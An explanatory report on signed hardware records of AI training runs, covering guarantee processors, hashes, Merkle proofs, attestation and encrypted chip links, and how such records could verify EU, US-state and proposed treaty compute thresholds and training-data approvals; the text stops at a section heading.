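# Signed Records of AI Training Computations as Proof of Approved Data and Compute Limits

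## What a signed training record is and what it would have to show

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialised chips. The chips process a large body of text or other data in portions, and after each portion they adjust the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output. A training record is metadata about a training run, including which chips took part, which data they read and how many arithmetic operations they carried out. If a device digitally signs the record, an outsider can check which device produced it and whether anyone has altered it since.

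The outsider might be a regulator at home or a foreign government under a treaty. Either may want proof of facts about the run from a developer that will not open up its model and data. A cloud provider could sometimes check these facts as a trusted go-between. But Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that under an international agreement, there may be nobody whom all sides would trust with such deep access. In the paper, published in April 2025, they propose putting an auditable component called a guarantee processor beside each AI chip to observe the chip's use and sign claims about it.

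Petrie and Aarne write that encrypted links between such chips would make it possible to verify the authenticity of metadata describing the compute graph, the chain of operations and data transfers behind a model. This, they write, could let outsiders verify that a regulator had approved the training data, or that "model parameters have not exceeded an operation limit". So far this is a design, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, repeats the estimate that high standards of physical security "could take several years" to reach.

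### What the limit counts

Related work makes clear that the phrase about parameters refers to a limit on the computation used to produce them, not on their number, so a small model can exceed the limit while a very large one stays under it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview that accompanies the technical report, describes tracing a model back to its random starting weights and summing every floating-point operation that contributed to the final ones. The operation limit applies to that sum. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform.

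A standard approximation shows how. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives it as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more.

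The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 family, has 405 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the training budget in Meta's paper. If the developer trained the same model on only 3 trillion tokens, the compute would fall to about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Only the first run would exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes a model to be among the most capable, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

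In one real pair of language models in the annex, the smaller model took more compute to train. The larger has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The smaller has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or some 1.7 times as much.

D counts every token processed, including repeats. A third model in the annex was trained on only 61 billion distinct tokens, but its developer ran through them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. A list of the data files would therefore be a poor guide to the compute, so a record meant to support claims about both data and compute needs entries for each. The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters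 on each token, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of replacing P with the number of active parameters.

Developers can also estimate compute without looking at the model, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The European Commission does this for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. With a peak of 300 trillion operations a second per chip and an assumed 50% utilisation, the estimate is about 10^23 FLOP. Both methods rely on figures that the developer reports, and the guidelines accept an error of 30%. A signed record is attractive because a device the developer does not control would supply the figures.

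### A compute graph in three steps

Petrie and Aarne build their compute graph from small operations on chunks of data. Some are mathematical, such as multiplying two matrices, and some only move data from one machine to another. Put in order, they give the full history of each chunk. A single round of training, reduced to its outline, looks like this:

```
data batch  --->  weight update  --->  new weights
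                        ^
                        |
                   old weights
```

Say the batch holds 16 million tokens and the model is the 405-billion-parameter one. By the approximation above, the update costs about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP. The new weights then serve as the old weights of the next round, so the whole run of 15.6 trillion tokens is this drawing repeated about 975,000 times, end to end. Each block could carry metadata along with it:

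| Block | Metadata that could travel with it |
|---|---|
| Data batch | Fingerprint of the batch; number of tokens; name and version of the dataset; reference to the approval, if there is one |
| Weight update | Identity of each chip and of its current session; type of operation; FLOP performed; version of the training code and settings; start and end times |
| New weights | Fingerprint of the new weights; fingerprint of the weights they replaced; running total of FLOP since the random start |

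Proposals differ in how fine-grained the record should be. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which comes out of software supply-chain security, works at the level of the whole run. It lists dataset identifiers and versions, code commits, a summary of the training settings, the type of chip, start and end times, and a fingerprint of the finished model. A signature ties the other entries to that fingerprint, so anyone who downloads the model can check that the claims belong to exactly that file. Petrie and Aarne's design for counting operations works at the level of individual transfers between chips. The data in each transfer begins with a log that lists every contributing chip session with its FLOP count, and a fingerprint for any data that came in from outside.

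A log like that would reveal a good deal about how a company trains its models. Petrie and colleagues address this by having guarantee processors condense the details into "receipts", signed statements of what data the chips processed and how much computation they used. For example, if low-level receipts record that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, the processors can merge them into one receipt for X + Y + Z, and then into a receipt that gives only an upper bound. The developer (the prover) gives that last receipt to the regulator (the verifier), who learns only that the total is below the limit.

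### The cryptography involved

The fingerprints in the table are hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes. Any change to the data changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. A regulator that has approved a dataset of several terabytes can keep just the hash. If the developer later changes a single word and presents the file as the approved one, its hash will not match the regulator's.

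A verifier often needs to check only whether one item is in a large collection, and a Merkle root makes this possible. For a collection of eight documents, the developer hashes each document, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that document 5 is in the collection, the developer provides the document and three hashes: the hash of document 6, the joint hash of documents 7 and 8, and the joint hash of documents 1 to 4. The verifier hashes document 5, combines the result with these three hashes to recompute the root, and checks that it matches the original. For a billion documents, the proof needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. The proof does not show what else the collection contains.

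Neither a hash nor a root shows who produced it, so the sender adds a tag. There are two kinds of tag, and they differ in whom they can convince. A message authentication code is a tag that sender and receiver both compute with the same secret key. If chip A sends chip B a block of weights with this code, B can recompute the code and be sure that the block came from a holder of the key and arrived intact. B cannot prove this to a regulator, because B could have made the tag too. According to *message authentication code (MAC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, these codes protect authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation, which means they do not stop a sender from later denying the message.

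A digital signature fills that gap with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not make one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how this works on an AI chip. The chip generates its own key pair and shares the public key before it starts measuring. It then signs each measurement, such as "3.9 × 10^19 operations in this session", so that a verifier anywhere can confirm the figure came from that chip.

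Signatures take more computation than shared-key codes, so a design for fast traffic between chips will rely on the codes. Petrie and Aarne's design does, and they acknowledge the resulting weakness. Each guarantee processor gives one key to all the chips that receive its data, so an attacker who breaks into a single receiver could forge messages from every source whose key it holds. As a partial remedy, they suggest that each processor occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of what it has sent so far.

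A signature alone doesn't show what program was running on the device that signed. For that, the verifier needs attestation, a signed statement by the device about its identity and its code. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet engineering document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a bank's server that refuses to deal with another system unless it can establish that the other system is in a known good state. For a guarantee processor, the verifier would compare the hash of the firmware in the attestation with the hash of the version that auditors had read. The code also needs protection from the machine's owner, which a trusted execution environment provides. This is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can attest to the code inside it. A program that counts operations could run there, and the company that owns the server would have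 no ordinary way to edit the count.

### Four questions about any record

All of these tools protect a statement once a device has made it. Getting from there to approved data or a respected limit takes more, and four questions cover the distance:

1. Is the record authentic? It should come from the stated device or signer, unaltered.
2. Is it accurate? It should describe what the hardware actually did.
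3. Is the set of records complete? It should leave out no relevant computation.
4. Does the recorded quantity answer the purpose of the rule?

Software engineers already distinguish the first three. SLSA, a standard for records of how developers built a program, calls for a signature made with a key that only the recording service can reach. It also requires the build system to generate the record, so that the system's customers cannot write their own. Its completeness rule is weaker, stating only that the record "should" be complete. It sets no minimum strength for the controls behind accuracy, because their purpose is to deter people who fear legal or financial penalties. Such penalties may do little to deter a government that is cheating on a treaty.

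Cryptography is best at showing that a record is authentic, provided the private key stays secret. Showing that the record is accurate is much harder. Suppose someone tampers with a cluster's operation meters so that they register only one operation in four. The security module on each chip would sign the low figure it receives, and a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be recorded as 9.5 × 10^24, just under a limit of 10^25. Every signature would be valid, and nobody would have altered the record afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering with meters among the likely attacks. Birkholz and colleagues explain why signing cannot catch it. A Trusted Platform Module, a common security chip, depends on another component to supply its measurements.

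This has happened outside AI. In 2025 a user got a Nikon camera to sign a picture as genuine even though the camera had captured no meaningful part of it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how the user did this without breaking the cryptography. Nikon responded by pausing the service and revoking every certificate it had issued, including those of people who had done nothing wrong, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

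A set of training records can be accurate but incomplete. A developer might train on two clusters and hand over the records of only one. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting, and it is why they want verifiers to know which devices a cluster contained. Petrie and Aarne worry about a subtler version, in which a developer saves the results of one run and feeds them into a second as "external data", so that the second run's counter starts from zero. If each run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, both records would be accurate and below 10^25 FLOP, but the final model would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Records of training data have the same weakness, since they can prove that the approved dataset was used without proving that nothing else was. To rule out such omissions, a developer has to account for everything that was done. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting, which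 means adding up all declared workloads and comparing the sum with the capacity of all the chips.

The last question remains even if a scheme passes the other three, because an accurate count may not include the same operations as the rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that their counter could miss work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at synthetic reasoning traces, which are much like the 90 discarded samples. A counter on the chip could also count too much. Chips often recompute intermediate values to save memory, and the counter would include those operations, although the guidelines let developers leave them out.

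A larger problem than the counting rules is that regulators care about what a model can do, which training compute indicates only roughly. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission calling compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Data approval has a similar problem. A matching hash would show that the run read the file the regulator approved. But if the rule is meant to keep material on building weapons out of the model, its success still depends on how carefully someone checked that file, and Petrie and Aarne expect that an auditor might only sample it.

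## The legal limits and data approvals that a record would serve

The compute figures in current law are thresholds for extra duties. A developer whose model crosses one may continue training but must, for example, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. A signed proof that a run stayed below the threshold would mainly show that those duties do not apply. Absolute limits on compute appear only in proposed treaties. Approval of training data is even rarer. Neither the EU nor the United States has an authority that approves the training set of a general-purpose model before a developer uses it. China's system comes closest, but it approves the service offered to the public rather than the training data.

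### Counting towards the EU threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider, the company that places it on the EU market, must evaluate it, reduce the risks and keep it secure. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A company could therefore prove that it had used only 6 × 10^24 FLOP and still have the same duties. A company above the threshold may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and must comply while the Commission considers the argument.

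The guidelines call for the provider to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which the model acquires its general abilities. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and describe how it arrived at it. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total, because everything it later does to the model counts as work on the same model. For example, if a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP before release and the provider then uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, the model crosses the threshold while already on the market. A signed record cannot replace the estimate, but it could supply the running total if the provider keeps adding to it after release.

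As a general rule, the total covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

| Work | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and later fine-tuning by the same provider | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the provider keeps private | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merged into this one or started from | Yes |
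| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Failed experiments from which only the staff learned something | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs then teach this one (distillation) | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training | No |

These exclusions can determine whether a developer exceeds the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 9 × 10^23 for private synthetic data and 6 × 10^23 for fine-tuning. The legal total is 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The developer also uses the same chips for evaluations, which take 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and a reward model, which takes 3 × 10^23. A meter that counted all the cluster's computation would read 1.05 × 10^25, and the developer would appear to have exceeded the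 threshold.

Distillation creates a much larger gap. A developer could train a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and use it to teach a smaller one with 10^24. The parent's training does not count towards the smaller model's total, although the smaller model gets much of its ability from the parent. A compute graph of the kind Petrie and colleagues describe would trace back into the parent's training, so it would have to mark where that training ends for its total to match the EU's.

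The guidelines also allow a 30% margin of error, which a provider need only meet in its own "best judgement". A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the model could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. An accurate hardware count would resolve such cases, but it would be far more exact than the guidelines currently require.

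According to Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The modifier often cannot find out the original figure, so the guidelines offer fixed substitutes. For a systemic-risk model, the substitute threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A signed record of the original run would let the modifier use the actual figure.

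The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined the threshold for the Commission's research service in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. A receipt that proves only that a training run stayed below 10^26 would not show whether it stayed below 10^25. If the developer keeps the detailed log behind the receipt, it can produce a new proof for a new threshold.

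### American thresholds

The first American threshold was ten times higher than the EU's. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these as clusters that exceed 10^20 operations a second and have network links of 100 gigabits a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

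California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that number of integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Every frontier developer has some duties, but the heaviest, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

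New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as close to California's law, with a few important differences. The original act covered models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses California's definition of a covered model. It also defines a "large" frontier developer by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives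 the threshold as $500 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. The EU counts only floating-point operations, and counts them equally whatever their numerical precision. California also counts integer operations, which some chips use for low-precision arithmetic. A developer that moved part of its training from floating-point to integer operations would therefore lower its EU count but not its Californian one. California's law also has no equivalent of the Commission's list of exclusions or its 30% margin, so a developer close to 10^26 has less guidance on what to count.

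### Who checks the figure

In all of these systems, the developer calculates its own compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published in April 2026, examined the EU's rules, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements. It found that all three relied on self-reported figures, and that none had set up an independent technical means of checking whether those figures were accurate or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Ansari credits the American order with showing that compute reporting is administratively workable, but adds that nobody tested its accuracy against companies that wanted to cheat. The state laws also rely on developers' own figures. A developer in California uses its own count to decide whether it has trained a frontier model, and the transparency reports required by the law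 do not have to include that count.

The EU has the strongest powers to question AI providers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the law but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission first used its powers in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests.

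When the Commission demands documents, it is still checking only a company's paperwork. It can fine the company for an incorrect or misleading answer, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, and it can move on to an evaluation if the answer falls short. But evaluators can test what a model does today much more easily than they can work out how many operations went into it a year ago. In November 2026 several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, as Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about compute use.

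The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* already requires providers to send their notifications through EU SEND, a platform that protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of documents. The Commission can therefore trust that a notification is authentic, but it still depends on the provider's own logs for the accuracy of the figure in it.

The United States has recently moved towards voluntary audits. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which states that each company "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nothing in the document legally compels the signers to do so. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to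 hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Such auditors could use signed training records, but an audit of a company's controls need not include a count of its computing operations.

### Ceilings in proposed treaties

Bans on training above a certain scale exist so far only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them, all from 2025, give compute thresholds: Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a "pause button" for AI chips, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four concentrate on verification methods and give no threshold.

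| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | Ban above | Ceiling on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | None given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP a second |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP a second |

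The lowest threshold for a ban is a thousandth of the highest. The first two proposals would have banned anyone from training the largest Llama 3 model, and the other two would have required Meta to get a licence.

A running total of FLOP cannot show whether a run stayed under the speed ceilings. At 10^19 FLOP a second, a run would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and at 10^20 it would need about four months. To show compliance, a record would need to give reliable start and end times and identify all the chips that were working together. Scher and colleagues' draft also sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which is the work that follows pre-training, such as fine-tuning. A verifier can apply that limit only if the record marks where pre-training ends and post-training begins.

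Low thresholds also increase the number of records. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumes for this chip, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about 40 years to reach the EU's threshold. A treaty at the lower level would therefore have to cover university groups and small companies as well as the few developers that current law is aimed at. Koopmanschap and Barten expect pressure to lower thresholds, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. They also find that hidden facilities become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100s, and inspectors cannot request records from clusters they don't know about.

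### What an approval of data would attach to

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to write a public summary of a model's training content and publish it when it brings the model to market. The EU has no approval of the kind that Petrie and Aarne have in mind. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies the summary's contents. The provider lists large public datasets by name. For material scraped from the web, it lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or for small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains. It describes user data and synthetic data in general terms. It must name private datasets obtained from third parties only if they are already publicly known.

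The summary leaves out most of the details that would identify an exact dataset. The provider does not have to list specific works or disclose the mix of sources, and it gives the size of the data only within three very broad ranges. The Commission allowed these omissions to balance the interests of copyright holders against trade secrets. But two quite different training sets could produce the same summary, so a hash of the training data cannot be checked against it. The European AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work. For models released before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to publish, and the Commission accepts gaps in the summary if the provider states and justifies them. Many providers of newer models were late too, since the 30 or so companies that received requests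 in August 2026 had not published their summaries.

China reviews training data more closely. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose publicly available service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set out what the assessment covers. A national standard that builds on it, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Assessors then read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole training set, of which at least 96% must pass. Software screens a further sample of at least 10% of the data, with a required pass rate of 98%.

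The provider may carry out this assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and the authorities review the results as part of the filing. Their acceptance lets the provider offer a named service to the public but does not certify a particular collection of files. Under the sampling rule, a set of a billion documents could pass even if up to 40 million of them would fail inspection. Still, a hash could be added more easily to this procedure than to any other existing one. The present rules do not require it, but the provider could compute a Merkle root of the full training set before the assessors drew their sample and include it in the filing. A training record could then show that the run used the set the assessors had sampled.

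Some researchers worry that models trained on detailed data about dangerous viruses could help someone design a more dangerous one. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, published in *Science* in 2026, proposes sorting data into "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would remain open, and only vetted users could work with the small part that poses the greatest risk. An approval would be a permit for a person or institution to use a controlled dataset. A custodian would hold the dataset in fixed versions that could be hashed, so a record could link a training run to both the hash and the permit.

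Showing that everyone else had left the data out would be harder. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Even a complete list of hashes of the training data would not prove such an exclusion, because changing one letter in a viral genome gives the file a new hash but leaves the biological information almost intact.

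### The fields each rule would need

The rules differ enough that no single total or hash would answer all of them. A record that served them all would need at least these fields:

| Rule | Fields in the record |
|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Floating-point operations for each piece of work; the purpose of that work; whether any synthetic data is public; links to the records of merged or starting weights |
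| EU one-third rule for modified models | Hash of the original model; its training compute; compute spent on the modification |
| California and New York, 10^26 operations | Integer and floating-point operations; later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; link to the record of any earlier model |
| Treaty ceilings | Total FLOP; separate total for post-training; start and end times; identity of every chip in the cluster |
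| EU public summary | Type of each data source; web domains and the amount taken from each; names of the models that generated synthetic data |
| Chinese assessment and filing | Hash of the full dataset from which assessors drew the sample; results of the sampling; version of the model and the service filed |
| Controlled biological data | Hash and version of the controlled dataset; permit and its holder; hashes of all other data the run read |

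A device beside the chip could measure some of these directly, such as the number of operations, the times and the hashes of incoming data. People have to supply others, such as a company's revenue, which is in its accounts, or a permit, which only the issuing authority can confirm. The purpose of a computation is the hardest field to check, because the chip performs the same operations whether a model answers 1,000 questions for a safety test or for a private training set. The EU's rules count the computation if it is for the training set but exempt it if it is for the safety test. A verifier could check the stated purpose only by tracking whether the answers are later used as training data, which requires a record of how each output moved from one computation to the next.

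## How AI chips would build and authenticate the compute graph

To follow a result from one computation to the next, a device has to observe the data that chips send each other. Each chip mostly multiplies matrices whether a cluster is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so observing a single chip reveals little. The two workloads differ in how data move between chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore want to put a component on the path between chips to record the data that pass, encrypt them and sign statements about them.

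### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The guarantee processor is a small computer in the same tamper-resistant enclosure as the AI chip. It runs the software that checks claims about the chip's work, so it needs its own clock, random numbers that nobody else can predict, and a private key for signing. In the overview by Petrie and colleagues, the enclosure erases that key if anyone tries to break in.

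A processor this simple is easier to audit than an AI chip. Its designers could publish the whole design without giving away the chipmaker's trade secrets, and inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen units. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same program on each and using the majority result. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not change the result, although a saboteur trying to disrupt the chip could target any of the three suppliers.

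A monitor outside the data path depends on readings that the chip's owner might falsify. An interlock sits on the path, so all data and instructions must pass through it to reach the chip. The engineers who build the interlock need to know little about the chip's internals, which makes it easier to adapt to new chip models.

An interlock closer to the chip can monitor more of the chip's data but has to process it faster. Nvidia's H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB of data a second with its own memory. It can exchange 900 GB a second with neighbouring chips over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, and 128 GB a second over PCIe, which leads to the wider network.

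Petrie and Aarne think the slow end is the most promising place for a design that outsiders could add to existing chips. They would modify or replace the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern cards already contain encryption circuits and programmable processors, and handle up to 100 GB a second. Amazon puts its own cards in servers with Nvidia chips and uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers. Other cloud companies also have their own cards and protocols, and replacing them would come at some cost.

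However, an interlock on a network card can monitor only the traffic that passes through the card. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, the chips communicate with each other over NVLink rather than through their network cards, so the interlock would miss that traffic. Designers could put the whole rack in one enclosure and treat it as a single device, or they could let the guarantee processor read the chips' memory as well. Both options have drawbacks. For example, an attacker who broke into a larger enclosure would get more chips, and technicians may need to open it more often for repairs.

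### How a cluster exchanges its keys

Before a run starts, the guarantee processors need to establish which devices belong to the cluster and give each other the means to read their messages. Petrie and Aarne describe seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which, using a unique ID for each.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices to which it has to send data.
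3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
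7. They load the key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

A chip that is not on the list receives only scrambled data, so an operator cannot add undeclared chips to the run. If step 3 uses an outside authority, a regulator or treaty body would also learn each cluster's layout before the cluster started work, and could limit how much data the devices exchange or for how long. The stored table removes the need for an outside authority, but someone has to write it, normally the manufacturer. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the manufacturing publish its own table, so that anyone can compare them.

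Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. Chips in AI training often send the same block of data to many others, and with a single key the sender has to encrypt the block only once. If all 100,000 devices in a cluster communicated with each other, they would need 100,000 session keys, compared with about 5 billion if each pair had its own. Each device would still have to encrypt its key for nearly 100,000 recipients at the start, but a central approval service could reduce that work.

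Some network switches do arithmetic on data in transit, such as adding up the results from several chips. They must be able to decrypt the data to do this, so they would need guarantee processors too.

### How the metadata travels with the data

The chips use the session keys for AES-GCM, a standard method that both encrypts and authenticates. For each message, the sender's circuit uses the session key and a nonce, a number it has never used with that key, to generate a stream of random-looking bits. It then combines the stream with the data bit by bit. The recipient generates the same stream to recover the data. Since the stream does not depend on the data, the circuit can prepare it in advance so that encryption adds almost no delay.

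The circuit also computes a short tag from the encrypted data and the key. The tag can also cover "associated data", which the sender leaves readable but wants to protect against changes. If anyone alters a single bit of either, the tag no longer matches. A guarantee processor can therefore put its metadata, such as the operations performed so far, in the same message as a block of weights and protect both with one tag. The recipient would notice if an attacker on the network moved the metadata to another block. If a sender uses the same nonce twice, an attacker may be able to work out secret key material and forge tags.

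As with any shared-key code, only devices that hold the key can verify the tags. Giving a regulator the session key would expose the traffic without proving which key holder made a given tag. So when a result leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor signs a certificate with its private key. The chips can exchange vast numbers of tagged messages during a run and sign only the few statements meant for outsiders.

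The shared keys also determine how much damage one compromised device can do. In a cluster of 100,000 devices that all send to each other, an attacker who breaks into one could impersonate any of them and read all their traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest occasional signed hashes as a remedy, but these would expose a forgery only when the next hash arrives, and they would not stop the attacker from reading traffic. The hashes also have to allow for lost packets, because a recipient that misses a packet will compute a different hash even if nobody has cheated.

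### What authentication costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM takes about 75 operations per byte, roughly 50 to encrypt and 25 to authenticate. They compare this with the peak speed of an H100, which is 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit integers:

share of the chip's capacity = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

For NVLink, the numerator is 900 × 10^9 × 75, or 6.75 × 10^13, which gives about 3%.

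| Traffic protected | Data per second | Equivalent share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, to the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |
| NVLink, to neighbouring chips | 900 GB | 3.4% |
| The chip's own memory | 3,000 GB | 11.4% |

The paper's figure for PCIe is 0.5%, but the formula printed beside it uses 3,000 GB a second, which would give 11% again. The correct input is 128 GB a second.

Dedicated circuits would probably do this work, so the percentages are a rough guide to the extra energy and board space needed. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an added cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political backing. By those estimates, developers might encrypt network traffic voluntarily and NVLink traffic if the law required it. Encrypting all memory traffic would need strong political support.

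Authenticating only some of the data would take less computation. The sender and recipient share a secret random seed that determines which blocks carry a real tag and which carry a fake one. If recipients check one block in 100, an attacker who alters 500 blocks will escape detection less than 1% of the time, but one who alters a single block will escape 99% of the time. This is a serious weakness for a training record, since one block may contain the whole operation count. Petrie and Aarne would therefore always authenticate the blocks that describe the compute graph. But if the weights sent with those blocks have no real tag, an attacker could swap the weights without altering the description. The scheme also leaves the data unencrypted.

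### Declaring the graph before or during a run
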